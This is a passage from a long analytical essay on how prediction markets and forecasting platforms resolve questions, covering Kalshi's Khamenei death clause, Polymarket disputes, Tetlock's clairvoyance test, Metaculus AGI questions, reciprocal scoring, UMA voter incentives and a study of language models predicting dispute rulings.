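The clause also changed what the price meant before the strikes. Let a be the chance that a leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that he dies in office first. If V is the fair price of Yes, and the price just before a death is still V, then

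V = a + dV, so V = a/(1 − d).

This is the probability that he leaves office alive, given that he doesn't die in office. Suppose he has a 2% chance of leaving office alive (a) and a 10% chance of dying in office (d). The probability that he stops being leader is then 12%, but a Yes contract is worth only 2.2 cents. If traders were pricing the clause correctly, someone who read the market price as the chance of a change of leader would have badly underestimated that chance.

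Risch paid 10 cents for the 1 March contract on 18 February. The plaintiffs themselves argue that death was the most likely way for Khamenei to leave office, and often the only realistic one. If so, a contract with this clause was worth very little, and the 10-cent price suggests that many buyers didn't know about the clause, which supports the plaintiffs' claim about disclosure. But a trader who knew about it could also have paid 10 cents, hoping that rumours of an attack would push up the price before the death, because Kalshi would then settle at the higher price.

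That possibility makes the exact time of the last price important, and reports differ on it. The clause refers to the price before the death. Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, refers to the last price before the news broke, while DL News refers to the last price before official confirmation. Because the news was moving prices that day, each moment could produce a different payout. The plaintiffs complain that Kalshi never explained which moment it chose.

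DeFi Rate also describes how three other platforms worded the same event:

| Platform | What the contract asked | Effect of a death in office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Will he leave office before 1 March? | Pays the last price before the death | Neither Yes nor No |
| Polymarket | Will he be out by 28 February? | Counts as being out | Yes, after a dispute |
| Gemini | Will he remain leader through 31 March? | Counts as not remaining | No |
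| PredictIt | Will he resign, be removed, leave or otherwise vacate office by 1 May? | Counts as vacating | Yes |

Gemini's No and PredictIt's Yes both record that he was gone. Only Kalshi's payout doesn't.

Polymarket's contract had no exception for death, but it had the same problem as the Strategy market would three months later. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and Khamenei died on the last day of the window. Some traders argued that the reports published that day were enough, and others that no consensus had formed in time. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that more than $115 million of bets were still unresolved on 3 March. The market had settled as Yes by the next day, according to Chepkova.

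This was only a weak precedent for the Strategy market. News of Khamenei's death had come out before the deadline, so voters could answer Yes without counting later evidence, whereas Strategy's filing came after its deadline. But the dispute showed traders that Polymarket's rules could leave unclear when proof had to exist.

### Which results a careful reader could have foreseen

The cases involve three different types of mismatch between the event and the recorded answer.

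| Case | Underlying event | Recorded answer | Type | What the text revealed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Happened in time | No | Missed event | A gap in the rules, but not how Polymarket would fill it |
| Mineral deal | Had not happened | Yes | False Yes | Loose terms, but also a source rule that favoured waiting |
| Khamenei on Kalshi | Happened in time | Last traded price | Excluded route | The result itself, in the full terms |

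The easiest special clauses to foresee are those that exclude one of the ways an event could happen. Kalshi left death out deliberately, for regulatory reasons, so its payout wasn't a mistake in the way that the mineral deal's Yes was. Chepkova writes that US law prohibits contracts that let people profit directly from a death or assassination. DeFi Rate's account is narrower, saying that the law gives the CFTC the power to prohibit contracts on assassination and war. On either account, a forecaster had reason to look for a clause about death in an American contract on an elderly leader whose country was facing attack.

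The details of such clauses vary, so forecasters need to read each one. Under one Kalshi contract on people leaving office, death does not satisfy the payout criterion. In its contract on who becomes US president, Kalshi uses the last traded price before the death, much as in the Khamenei market. A third contract, on departures from a role, allows Kalshi to settle at a "last fair price" of its own choosing. If Yes is trading at 30 cents when the person dies, Yes holders could get nothing under the first contract, 30 cents under the second, and whatever Kalshi considers fair under the third.

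Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* notes that Kalshi's March 2026 rulebook amendment replaced this patchwork with a general rule for contracts about a person. Regulation may also make such exclusions more predictable. Cahill, a law firm, summarises CFTC rules under which a contract on whether a leader will be "out of office" has to exclude unlawful removal. Such a contract might therefore not resolve Yes after a coup, even if every newspaper reported that the leader had left office.

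All this depends on having the full terms. An AI forecaster that receives only a market's title and the summary on the trading page can't find a clause that isn't in its prompt, however carefully it reads. The Kalshi plaintiffs say they were in the same position.

Missed events like the Strategy sale are partly foreseeable. A careful reader could see that the company would probably disclose a sale late and that the rules set no deadline for evidence, but could not know that Polymarket would decide not to count late disclosure. The contract's wording favoured Yes, so a forecaster who followed it closely would have been more confident in the wrong answer than one who only noticed the missing deadline. Across the 185,550 Polymarket questions in Nechepurenko's records, question creators issued fewer than one clarification per hundred. That rate is a sensible starting estimate for an ordinary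 question, but it is far too low once a real event has exposed a gap in the rules and a lot of money depends on the outcome.

Galaxy suggests that each market should state from the start whether the date of the event or the date of confirmation governs. Forecasters could then work out from the text how most disputes like Strategy's would resolve. The drawback is that some markets would, under their stated rules, resolve No for events that took place.

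The false Yes on the mineral deal was the hardest to foresee. The loose wording justified a somewhat higher probability than a contract requiring a signature would have. But the rules named official sources, Polymarket had said it was too early to resolve the market, and the deadline was days away. A forecaster who read these details carefully would have had good reason to expect the market to stay open, and would have scored worse than someone who knew nothing about the rules and said 50%.

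## The case for forecasting the written criteria

The argument for forecasting the written criteria is that without a text fixed in advance, nobody could say which forecaster had done better. But forecasting the criteria isn't always rewarded, as the mineral-deal market showed.

### Something to check against

Suppose a commentator warns that a policy "might" lead to a coup. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, so no outcome proves the commentator wrong. Even after a firmer prediction, if the coup doesn't come, the commentator can say that it almost did or that it is still on its way. Written criteria remove both excuses by setting a deadline and defining whether a failed attempt counts.

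People have to agree on the wording beforehand because afterwards everyone knows which reading helps whom. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of pundits who predict "increased Chinese aggression this year" and then give themselves high marks whatever happens. It contrasts this prediction with the question of whether anyone will die in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea. The more specific wording leaves much less room for argument, though still some, as the stabbing in the Yellow Sea showed.

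A fixed text is even more necessary when forecasts are probabilities, because a single No doesn't refute a forecast of 70%. The usual check is whether about seven in ten of many such forecasts came out Yes. Suppose 60 out of a hundred clearly came true, 30 clearly didn't and ten are open to argument. A forecaster who gets to decide those ten can count them all as Yes and appear perfectly calibrated.

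### Comparing two forecasters

Two analysts with identical views about the South China Sea could give different forecasts because they read the question differently. Say both see a 10% chance of a deadly clash between navies and a 40% chance of any deadly incident involving government forces. One thinks the question covers only clashes between navies and forecasts 10%, while the other thinks it covers any such incident and forecasts 40%. If the resolver uses the broader reading and the analysts' shared estimate is right, the first has an expected Brier score of 0.33 and the second 0.24. The difference in reading alone creates a gap of 0.09, which is nearly as large as the average score of Metaculus's crowd forecast in 2021.

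Comparisons between AI systems also depend on a shared answer key. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 settled Polymarket events, with and without tools for searching dated news. Every model's average Brier score improved with the tools. We can credit the tools for this only because each model faced the same questions and answer key both times.

Tetlock would like to use such comparisons in public debates. Supporters and opponents of austerity, for instance, would each write ten or twenty questions that they expected to answer better than the other side. Both sides would answer all the questions, and a side would win by doing better on its opponents' questions as well as its own. Neither side could safely agree to this if the other could reinterpret its own questions afterwards.

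### What a trader has bought

On a market, the written criteria also define what a trader has bought. Polymarket Guide's *Rule Pitfalls* describes a market called "Yoon in jail before September?" whose rules required only that law enforcement arrest or detain Yoon. The title later became "Yoon arrested before September?", but the rules stayed the same. A trader who had read the rules could reasonably pay more for Yes than one who relied on the original title. Resolving the market by that title would have transferred money from traders who read the rules to traders who didn't.

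*Systematizing Epistemics* gives two general reasons for having rules. People may not trust whoever makes the decision, and they may want to know in advance what the decision will be. A driver can check a speedometer against a speed limit but can only guess what a police officer would call unsafe. One commenter on the post became much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a US election market.

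Some contracts leave the resolver no discretion. In Polymarket's "up-down" markets, a formula compares an asset's average price at the start and end of a period, and Up wins if the final price is equal or higher. An unchanged price therefore pays the Up side even though nothing has risen, but every trader can see this rule beforehand.

### The clairvoyance test

Question writers have a standard test for whether a text is clear enough. It comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make choices under uncertainty, partly by turning experts' judgments into probabilities. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) advise interviewers to consider whether a clairvoyant could give the value of the uncertain quantity as a single number without asking for clarification.

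"The price of wheat in 1980" is poorly defined because a clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. The manual replaces it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange.

The test separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the wording. A clairvoyant already knows what will happen, so any question they still need to ask must be about the wording. For example, someone who had foreseen every photograph of Zelenskyy in The Hague would still have had to ask what counted as a suit.

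The improved wheat question doesn't mention the kind of wheat, although that was on the manual's list. The exchange's standard contract may specify it, but the omission is easy to overlook because authors know what they meant and fill in the missing words without noticing. The test probably works better when someone other than the author plays the clairvoyant.

In the interviews the manual describes, a poor definition does limited harm because the interviewer and the expert can revise it together. A tournament puts the same question to many strangers, who may each fill a gap in the definition differently. For Tetlock, a question passes the test if people can settle it within a certain time with little room for debate. Forecasters now associate the test with him, though it predates the IARPA tournament by more than thirty years.

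### How platforms and test designers put it

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* list "Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test" among their requirements. Question writers should leave resolvers little discretion, think through edge cases and provide fallbacks in case a source disappears. They may put tedious detail in the fine print, but the title must not mislead readers about how the question might resolve. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless they are important enough.

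One of its examples of a question that does not easily pass is "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because governments now seldom declare war and speak instead of "police actions" or "special military operations". Another is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators didn't supply, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from other goals.

Ye and colleagues give similar instructions to the AI agents in their test. In the prompt for agents with research tools, they first tell the agents to read the resolution criteria exactly, and they warn that "A forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning." They also advise the agents to search for any source named in the criteria.

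The warning is wrong if taken literally. The test uses Brier scores, on which zero is perfect, so an agent that trusted the exact words would have a reason to forecast the wrong quantity. The intended meaning is obvious but exaggerated, because the scoring has no special penalty for misreading. If Yoon is both arrested and jailed, a forecaster who predicted the jailing can score as well as one who predicted the arrest. Misreading a question affects the score only when it changes the forecast, and on a single question it can even improve the score by luck.

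The answer key also differs slightly from the prompt. For a yes-or-no question, Ye and colleagues take the answer from the final price of a Yes share, counting 99 cents or more as Yes and one cent or less as No. That price follows the resolver's ruling, so the difference matters only if the ruling departs from the written criteria.

### When the text runs out

No question writer can foresee every outcome. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in some domains and worse in most others, so a forecaster who follows the text can't tell from it how the question would resolve.

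According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, platforms mainly handle ambiguous questions by invalidating them or by asking an arbiter to decide. If the platform invalidates them, forecasting the written criteria is still the right policy. Suppose that in 100 similar cases, the criteria would clearly give Yes in 20 and No in 70, and would be ambiguous in 10. The best forecast is 20 out of 90, or about 22%, because the platform would invalidate the 10 ambiguous cases.

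If an arbiter decides, let g be the chance that the text runs out, c the chance of Yes when it doesn't, and h the chance that the arbiter says Yes when it does. The probability of a recorded Yes is

q = (1 − g)c + gh, so q − c = g(h − c).

A forecaster who considers only the text and reports c is therefore wrong by at most g. If g is 2%, the error is at most two percentage points and the average Brier penalty is at most 0.0004. This answers the objection well for an ordinary question that has just opened, but not once something unforeseen has happened and g is close to 1, as in the suit market.

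Authors can reduce g by adding clauses, and Metaculus asks them to allow for "unknown unknowns", which nobody can do completely. But extra clauses can make a question worse. A reply under *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a rule that the last posted value counts if a data source is discontinued. That removes the ambiguity, but a question about 2030 could then depend on a figure from 2026.

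The post argues for giving more weight to what an author intended, but the same reply says intent shouldn't change the resolution when the wording is clear. That is a large concession to the case for forecasting the written criteria, though people don't always agree on what is clear. Another commenter recalled a question that they and its author had both thought completely unambiguous, but that a third forecaster had found unclear.

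### A clear question about the wrong thing

Wording can also be clear and still miss what people want to know. *H.R. 2280* (2021) was a bill in the U.S. Congress to combat gun trafficking and "straw purchases", in which one person buys a gun for another. In the discussion under *Systematizing Epistemics*, a commenter proposed a hypothetical question on whether Democrats would pass it with 51 votes in the Senate. A clairvoyant could easily answer that, but the commenter warned that Congress might put the bill's content into another bill, and the question would then resolve No even though the policy had passed.

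Much the same thing happened to Kelly's bill, H.R. 2280. The last action ProPublica lists for it is its referral to a subcommittee in October 2021. On 8 June 2022 the House passed a larger package, the Protecting Our Kids Act, which incorporated Kelly's bill, according to the H-F Chronicle, a newspaper in her district. But on 25 June President Biden instead signed a different bill, S. 2938. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024) explains that the provisions of S. 2938 prohibited straw purchases and gun trafficking more explicitly than before. S. 2938 had begun as a bill to name a courthouse in Florida, so a question about that bill number could have misled people in the opposite direction.

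The question about H.R. 2280 would have provided little information about whether Congress acted against straw purchases. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Congress would act, and a 10% chance that it would use this bill if it did. A No was then 90% likely if Congress acted and certain if it didn't. Learning that the answer was No should have lowered the probability that Congress had acted from 20% to about 18%.

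Defenders of the written criteria can reply that this is a fault in the question and doesn't justify forecasters answering a different one, because writing a question and answering it are separate jobs. Stael von Holstein and Matheson did not think clarity was enough. The first principle on their list is to choose only quantities that matter to the decision, and the clairvoyance test comes later.

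The reply under *Systematizing Epistemics* suggests asking whether Congress would enact "a bill such as H.R.2280 limiting or banning straw purchases", but notes that this would be harder to resolve. "Banning" is a particular problem because straw purchases were already illegal under the background-check laws, so a resolver might have to decide whether a more explicit prohibition was a new ban. A better question would have been whether Congress would create a separate federal offence of straw purchasing in any bill. That wording would have avoided most of this difficulty and been nearly as clear as the original, and the answer would have been Yes.

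Larger concerns are harder to capture in one question. Metaculus suggests several narrower questions for judging whether the United States will decline as a world power, including whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar will cease to be the leading reserve currency. When Tetlock proposed a similar set of questions about China, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the separate incidents might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, but thought they could still shift the debate toward one side.

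This division of labour depends heavily on question writers, and forecasters often receive a poor question when it is too late to change it. On this view, a forecaster in 2021 should have given H.R. 2280 a low probability even while expecting its content to pass in another bill. That would have been fair to everyone else answering the question, but it would have misled a gun dealer who looked up the forecast to see whether the law was about to change.

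## The case for forecasting the underlying event

The gun dealer has to plan for whatever law Congress passes, regardless of its bill number. Most people who consult forecasts also act on events, so the probability that a question resolves yes under its wording helps them only to the extent that the wording matches the event.

### What readers want

David Manheim develops this argument in *Systematizing Epistemics*. People who make predictions usually want clear rules, but their readers, including those who write and sponsor the questions, want "fidelity with intent". Manheim's example is a question meant to forecast how many COVID-19 cases would occur in the first half of 2020. Health authorities could count only the cases they tested for, so forecasters could be predicting how fast tests would become available. Such forecasts would badly mislead a hospital manager who needed to know how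 many patients to expect, because slow testing lowers the official count without preventing any infections.

Manheim compares forecasting with accounting. American standards consist largely of detailed rules, and companies exploit each gap until someone writes a new rule. International standards rely more on principles, such as representing a company's finances accurately. A company that ended its financial year on 18 December to hide a loss on the 23rd would violate that principle even if no rule fixed the date. Manheim wants similar principles for forecasting questions. If a source has stopped updating, still displays an old value and directs readers to a replacement, the resolver should try to establish what happened in the world, even though the criteria name the old source.

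One commenter summarized the proposal as a rule that the spirit of a question should prevail over the letter whenever they conflict. The commenter thought this reasonable but unproven, and worried that the harm from less predictable rulings would outweigh the benefit of more accurate ones. Manheim agreed with the rule but found it too vague, and narrowed it in the reply mentioned earlier so that intent decides only where the wording is ambiguous.

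The narrower version doesn't fit Manheim's example of the outdated source. Criteria that name a source are clear about where the answer comes from, yet Manheim would still depart from them when the source is outdated. The strongest case for forecasting the underlying event uses this example without conceding that forecasters should follow the criteria whenever they are clear.

### Questions as proxies

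In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil of the research organisation Rethink Priorities treats a written question as a proxy for what its author cares about. Gil calls a question misaligned to the extent that it fails to capture this, even if its wording is clear.

Tradesports, a betting exchange, had a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time. But the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department declined to comment because it considered the details a national security matter. Tradesports settled the contract as No, and its spokesman said traders were obliged to know the rules.

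Gil asks who is hurt by such a mismatch. If forecasters foresee it and adjust, the person who asked the question gets a number that partly reflects the Pentagon's press policy. If they forecast the launch, they lose money or points, but the asker learns what they wanted to know. Gil thinks the traders in this case had mostly been forecasting the launch.

Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of happening and the Pentagon would confirm half of all launches, so the chance of a recorded Yes is 30%. A shipping company would lose $1 million if a launch closed its route, and it can avoid the loss by rerouting its ships for $400,000, so it should reroute if the chance of a launch is above 40%. A manager who sees a forecast of 30% will keep the ships where they are, at an expected cost of $600,000, which is $200,000 more than rerouting. The manager could recover the 60% by dividing 30% by the chance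 of confirmation, but the forecaster worked out that chance and didn't publish it. A forecaster who reports 60% gives the company the number it needs and adds an average penalty of 0.09 to their own Brier score.

A literal rule can also give traders a reason to tamper with the proxy. Gil quotes a trader's account of a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rules subtracted the account's total at the start of the week from its total at the end, so deleting old tweets lowered the count. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and promised more if he deleted a lot of tweets, and he did. At least one person made $30,000. If the contract had resolved on how many times he posted that week, paying him to delete tweets would have been pointless.

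### Two dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. Metaculus has two long-running questions about it, and each requires a single system to pass four tests. The older question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The tests given below for the harder question, on "general AI", come from a copy of it on the play-money betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and from a summary on Longterm Wiki. In a Turing test, judges converse with hidden people and machines and try to tell which is which.

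| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Reasoning and knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | High scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | High scores on APPS, a set of programming problems |
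| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Robotic capabilities |
| Estimate in October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Estimate in mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The mid-2026 dates come from a Metaculus question list that showed both questions as unresolved. By late 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to 15 April 2030, and that question was still open.

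AI models may already have passed most of the tests for weakly general AI. Blockchain News reports a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted every test as passed except the Atari game. This report is second-hand, and Mollick's count combines the results of several models, while the question requires one system to pass every test. It would also be hard to show that a model trained on much of the internet had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, as the question requires. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the estimated date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks, while the date for general AI moved by more than two and a half years. This may be because the date for weakly general AI now depends largely on when somebody runs the remaining tests.

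Readers rarely see these details. Longterm Wiki lists the harder question's date as the "Metaculus median AGI forecast", and Metaculus uses the bare term in the titles of related questions, such as whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Taking the titles at face value leads to a contradiction. In mid-2026 forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after "(weak) AGI". Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the first *general* AI system. Medians from different groups of forecasters needn't add up, and the ranges are wide. But the order makes more sense if some forecasters expect a requirement such as the robotics test to delay the "general" question's resolution after AI has surpassed people at intellectual work.

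The mismatch is hard to correct for because the criteria may be too easy in some ways and too hard in others, compared with the ordinary idea of AGI. Longterm Wiki notes that a system could pass every test and still not work independently enough to replace human workers. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that its author wouldn't feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. On the other hand, an AI that could do every office job would fail if it was clumsy with robot hands, or if judges could spot it because it knew too much. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters are answering the criteria rather than the title.

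A young person choosing a career has good reason to want a forecast about jobs rather than Atari games. But one difficulty with forecasting the underlying event is that two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may have different events in mind.

### Many small questions about a large one

The AGI questions are an extreme case of the trade-off between rigour and relevance that Tetlock described in his 2015 lecture. He compared forecasting tournaments, as some critics do, to a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers know how to measure the accuracy of an answer but have no comparable way to measure the quality of a question. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives an example from business. An executive wants a forecast of "market conditions", which nobody can score. Forecasters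 can instead predict the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022, but that may have little to do with the executive's decision.

Tetlock's remedy, as mentioned earlier, is to ask a cluster of narrow questions about each broad one. To connect them, he suggests asking how likely each narrow result would be if one view of the broad question were correct, and how likely if the rival view were. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds on the broad question by this ratio updates them. If the narrow results are independent once we fix which view is correct, the ratios multiply:

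posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. Five incidents then occur, each 1.5 times as likely if China is becoming more aggressive as if it isn't. One incident alone raises the probability to 39%, and all five raise it to 76% if they are independent. But if all five grew out of one naval exercise, the right answer could be close to 39%. A cluster of questions can therefore make an analyst too confident if the questions overlap.

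*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* treats the link between narrow and broad questions as an unsolved problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is one attempt to solve it. In that study, experts proposed narrow questions according to how much each answer should change a forecast on the broad one. Metaculus hosts the resulting series, which consists of an "ultimate question", whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and the four nearer-term indicators that the study found most informative. For each indicator, forecasters estimate the ultimate probability twice, first assuming the indicator resolves Yes and then No. The bigger the gap between the two estimates, the more a reader would learn from that indicator.

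Forecasters can receive scores on the indicators fairly soon. The ultimate question cannot resolve No until 2100, and if it resolved Yes, almost nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

### Scoring without an outcome

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. One way around this is to score forecasters against other people's judgments. In his lecture, Tetlock mentioned a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts would consider Russia more aggressive at the end of 2016 than in 2015, which would remove the need to define "aggressive".

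Reciprocal scoring does not require a later verdict. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful, unbiased and equally well informed has no better strategy than to work out and report the most accurate answer.

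To test the method, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of June 2021. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, a second that prizes would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a lottery would decide. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. So predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which covered people's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the panel group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

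This supports the method less than it appears to. The panel presumably consisted of the study's 17 superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to predict a panel whose own forecasts are judged against real outcomes. On an unanswerable question, neither the panel nor the people predicting it can be judged that way.

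In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. However, teams that agree can still share an error. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2021, without any new policy, was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September.

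Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail:

- A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has a reason to copy the bias. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was small.
- Private information goes to waste if its holder doubts that the other group has it. With 50 people on the other team, each with a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With 12 people, it is 28%.
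- Everyone can get a good score by giving the same lazy answer. The researchers argue that one forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this, provided the others care enough about the prize.
- Friends on different teams can agree on their answers.

The method also doesn't remove wording problems. Suppose a forecaster would say 20% on a literal reading of a question and 60% on the intended one, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the other group is using the literal reading. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, the best report is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 32%, which isn't the forecaster's estimate under either reading.

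### Whether anyone can predict the spirit

The main objection to settling questions by their spirit is that it gives the resolver discretion, and forecasters can't predict how the resolver will use it. Gil accepts that this can cause problems. People who wanted to think about the world have to think about an arbiter instead, and some won't take part because they find that dull or suspect the arbiter of corruption.

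Gil replies that these drawbacks are significant only when the arbiter's decision is hard to predict. If the purpose of a question is obvious and forecasters trust the arbiter, they can forecast the event itself. The missile contract supports this. It was clearly about a launch, and whether a missile had flown was easier to establish than whether the Pentagon would comment on it. Under the literal rule, the outcome in effect depended on the discretion of a government department instead of that of Tradesports.

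Detailed criteria don't eliminate discretion either. If people disagree about whether an AI system has met the four tests for general AI, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Manheim argues that every method of resolving questions requires trusting somebody, and that writing all the rules in advance only moves that trust to whoever writes them.

But Manheim also concedes that ambiguity works badly in a large and varied group, whose members can't be sure what the others take for granted. Polymarket's traders are such a group, and they couldn't have agreed on the purpose of the suit question. Ambiguity is much less of a problem for a company that runs forecasts for its own managers, because the managers can tell forecasters which decision depends on the answer.

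## The case for forecasting the decision of whoever settles the question

A successful Polymarket trader known as RememberAmalek told CoinDesk during the suit dispute that he sometimes bet on UMA's resolutions rather than on the underlying facts, according to a copy of the interview in Cryptonewz's *'This Isn’t Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* (2025).

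Scores and payouts follow the recorded answer, so the event and the wording matter to a forecaster only as far as they affect the resolver's choice. Lawyers similarly tell a client what a court will probably decide, even if they think the court would be wrong.

On most questions, forecasting the resolver's decision instead of the event itself makes almost no difference. RememberAmalek won $300,000 on Zohran Mamdani's upset victory in New York's mayoral primary by finding flaws in the polls, and no resolver was likely to get the winner wrong. Traders dispute only about one in a hundred proposed resolutions on Polymarket. Studying the resolver helps mainly when the event is over but the answer is still unsettled.

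Forecasters can start with a resolver's past rulings, but usually few are similar enough to help. Suppose a resolver chose the stricter reading in six of eight similar disputes. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary case on each side, which gives a 7 in 10, or 70%, chance of the stricter reading in the next dispute. Deciding which disputes are similar is harder than doing this calculation. The May ruling on Zelenskyy's earlier outfit was an unusually close match, and a trader who relied on it would have correctly predicted the ruling on his June outfit.

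### How UMA's voters decide

Voters' incentives matter as well as precedent. RememberAmalek complained that UMA's penalty for voting with the minority leads people to vote for the answer they expect to win instead of the one they believe is correct. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* makes the same point about the suit vote.

Take a small voter who believes Yes is correct but can't change the result. Let m be the chance that No wins, L the loss from voting with the minority, and B the value the voter places on voting honestly. A Yes vote costs mL on average and a No vote costs (1 − m)L, so the voter chooses Yes only if

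B > (2m − 1)L.

If m is 90%, a voter has to value honesty at more than 80% of the penalty to vote honestly. A forecaster in this situation learns more from finding out how voters expect each other to vote than from looking at another photograph.

UMA voters commit to their answers before anyone reveals them, which makes copying harder, but they argue on Discord beforehand. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralized prediction markets, compares such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the contestant that the other judges will pick. It adds that the system often works because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to settle on. So a forecaster can't ignore the facts and the rules altogether, because voters who are guessing about each other usually start from them.

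A forecaster has to understand only a small number of voters. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Dina wrote in June 2026 that nine holders had half the voting power. After the suit ruling, The Defiant reported that the top ten voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or roughly 30% of the number used in an average vote. These counts come from different dates and don't all measure the same thing, and one person may own several wallets. Still, voting power is concentrated enough to worry ordinary traders, and that concentration makes the vote easier to predict.

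Some voters also have money on the answer. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. One small holder among hundreds of voters is enough for a dispute to be counted, so the figure doesn't show that interested voters decided a fifth of disputes. It would also miss any stake held in an account that nobody has linked to a voter. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion."

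### Can a language model predict the ruling?

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models with web search could reproduce the final answers to 259 Polymarket questions that traders had disputed. They told five models to apply Polymarket's rules using only information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model three times and used its majority answer.

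| Model | Agreement with the final answer | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 of 259 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 of 259 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 of 259 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 of 259 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The first three models differ by only four markets, too few to rank them. A forecaster who had given 90% to whatever DeepSeek answered would have had an average Brier score of about 0.093, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. That would be a useful result on disputed questions, and today's models are considerably stronger. (The models did much worse when Wen and colleagues asked them to predict, from the rules alone, which markets would end in dispute.)

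But the models may not have worked out the answers from the rules and the evidence. Wen and colleagues describe no date limit except the instruction in the prompt, and a web search can still return later articles. Even a model that followed the instruction could have used the market price or the arguments between voters, because both existed before the decision. Wen and colleagues don't compare the models with the price, so it isn't clear that the models would have given a trader any new information.

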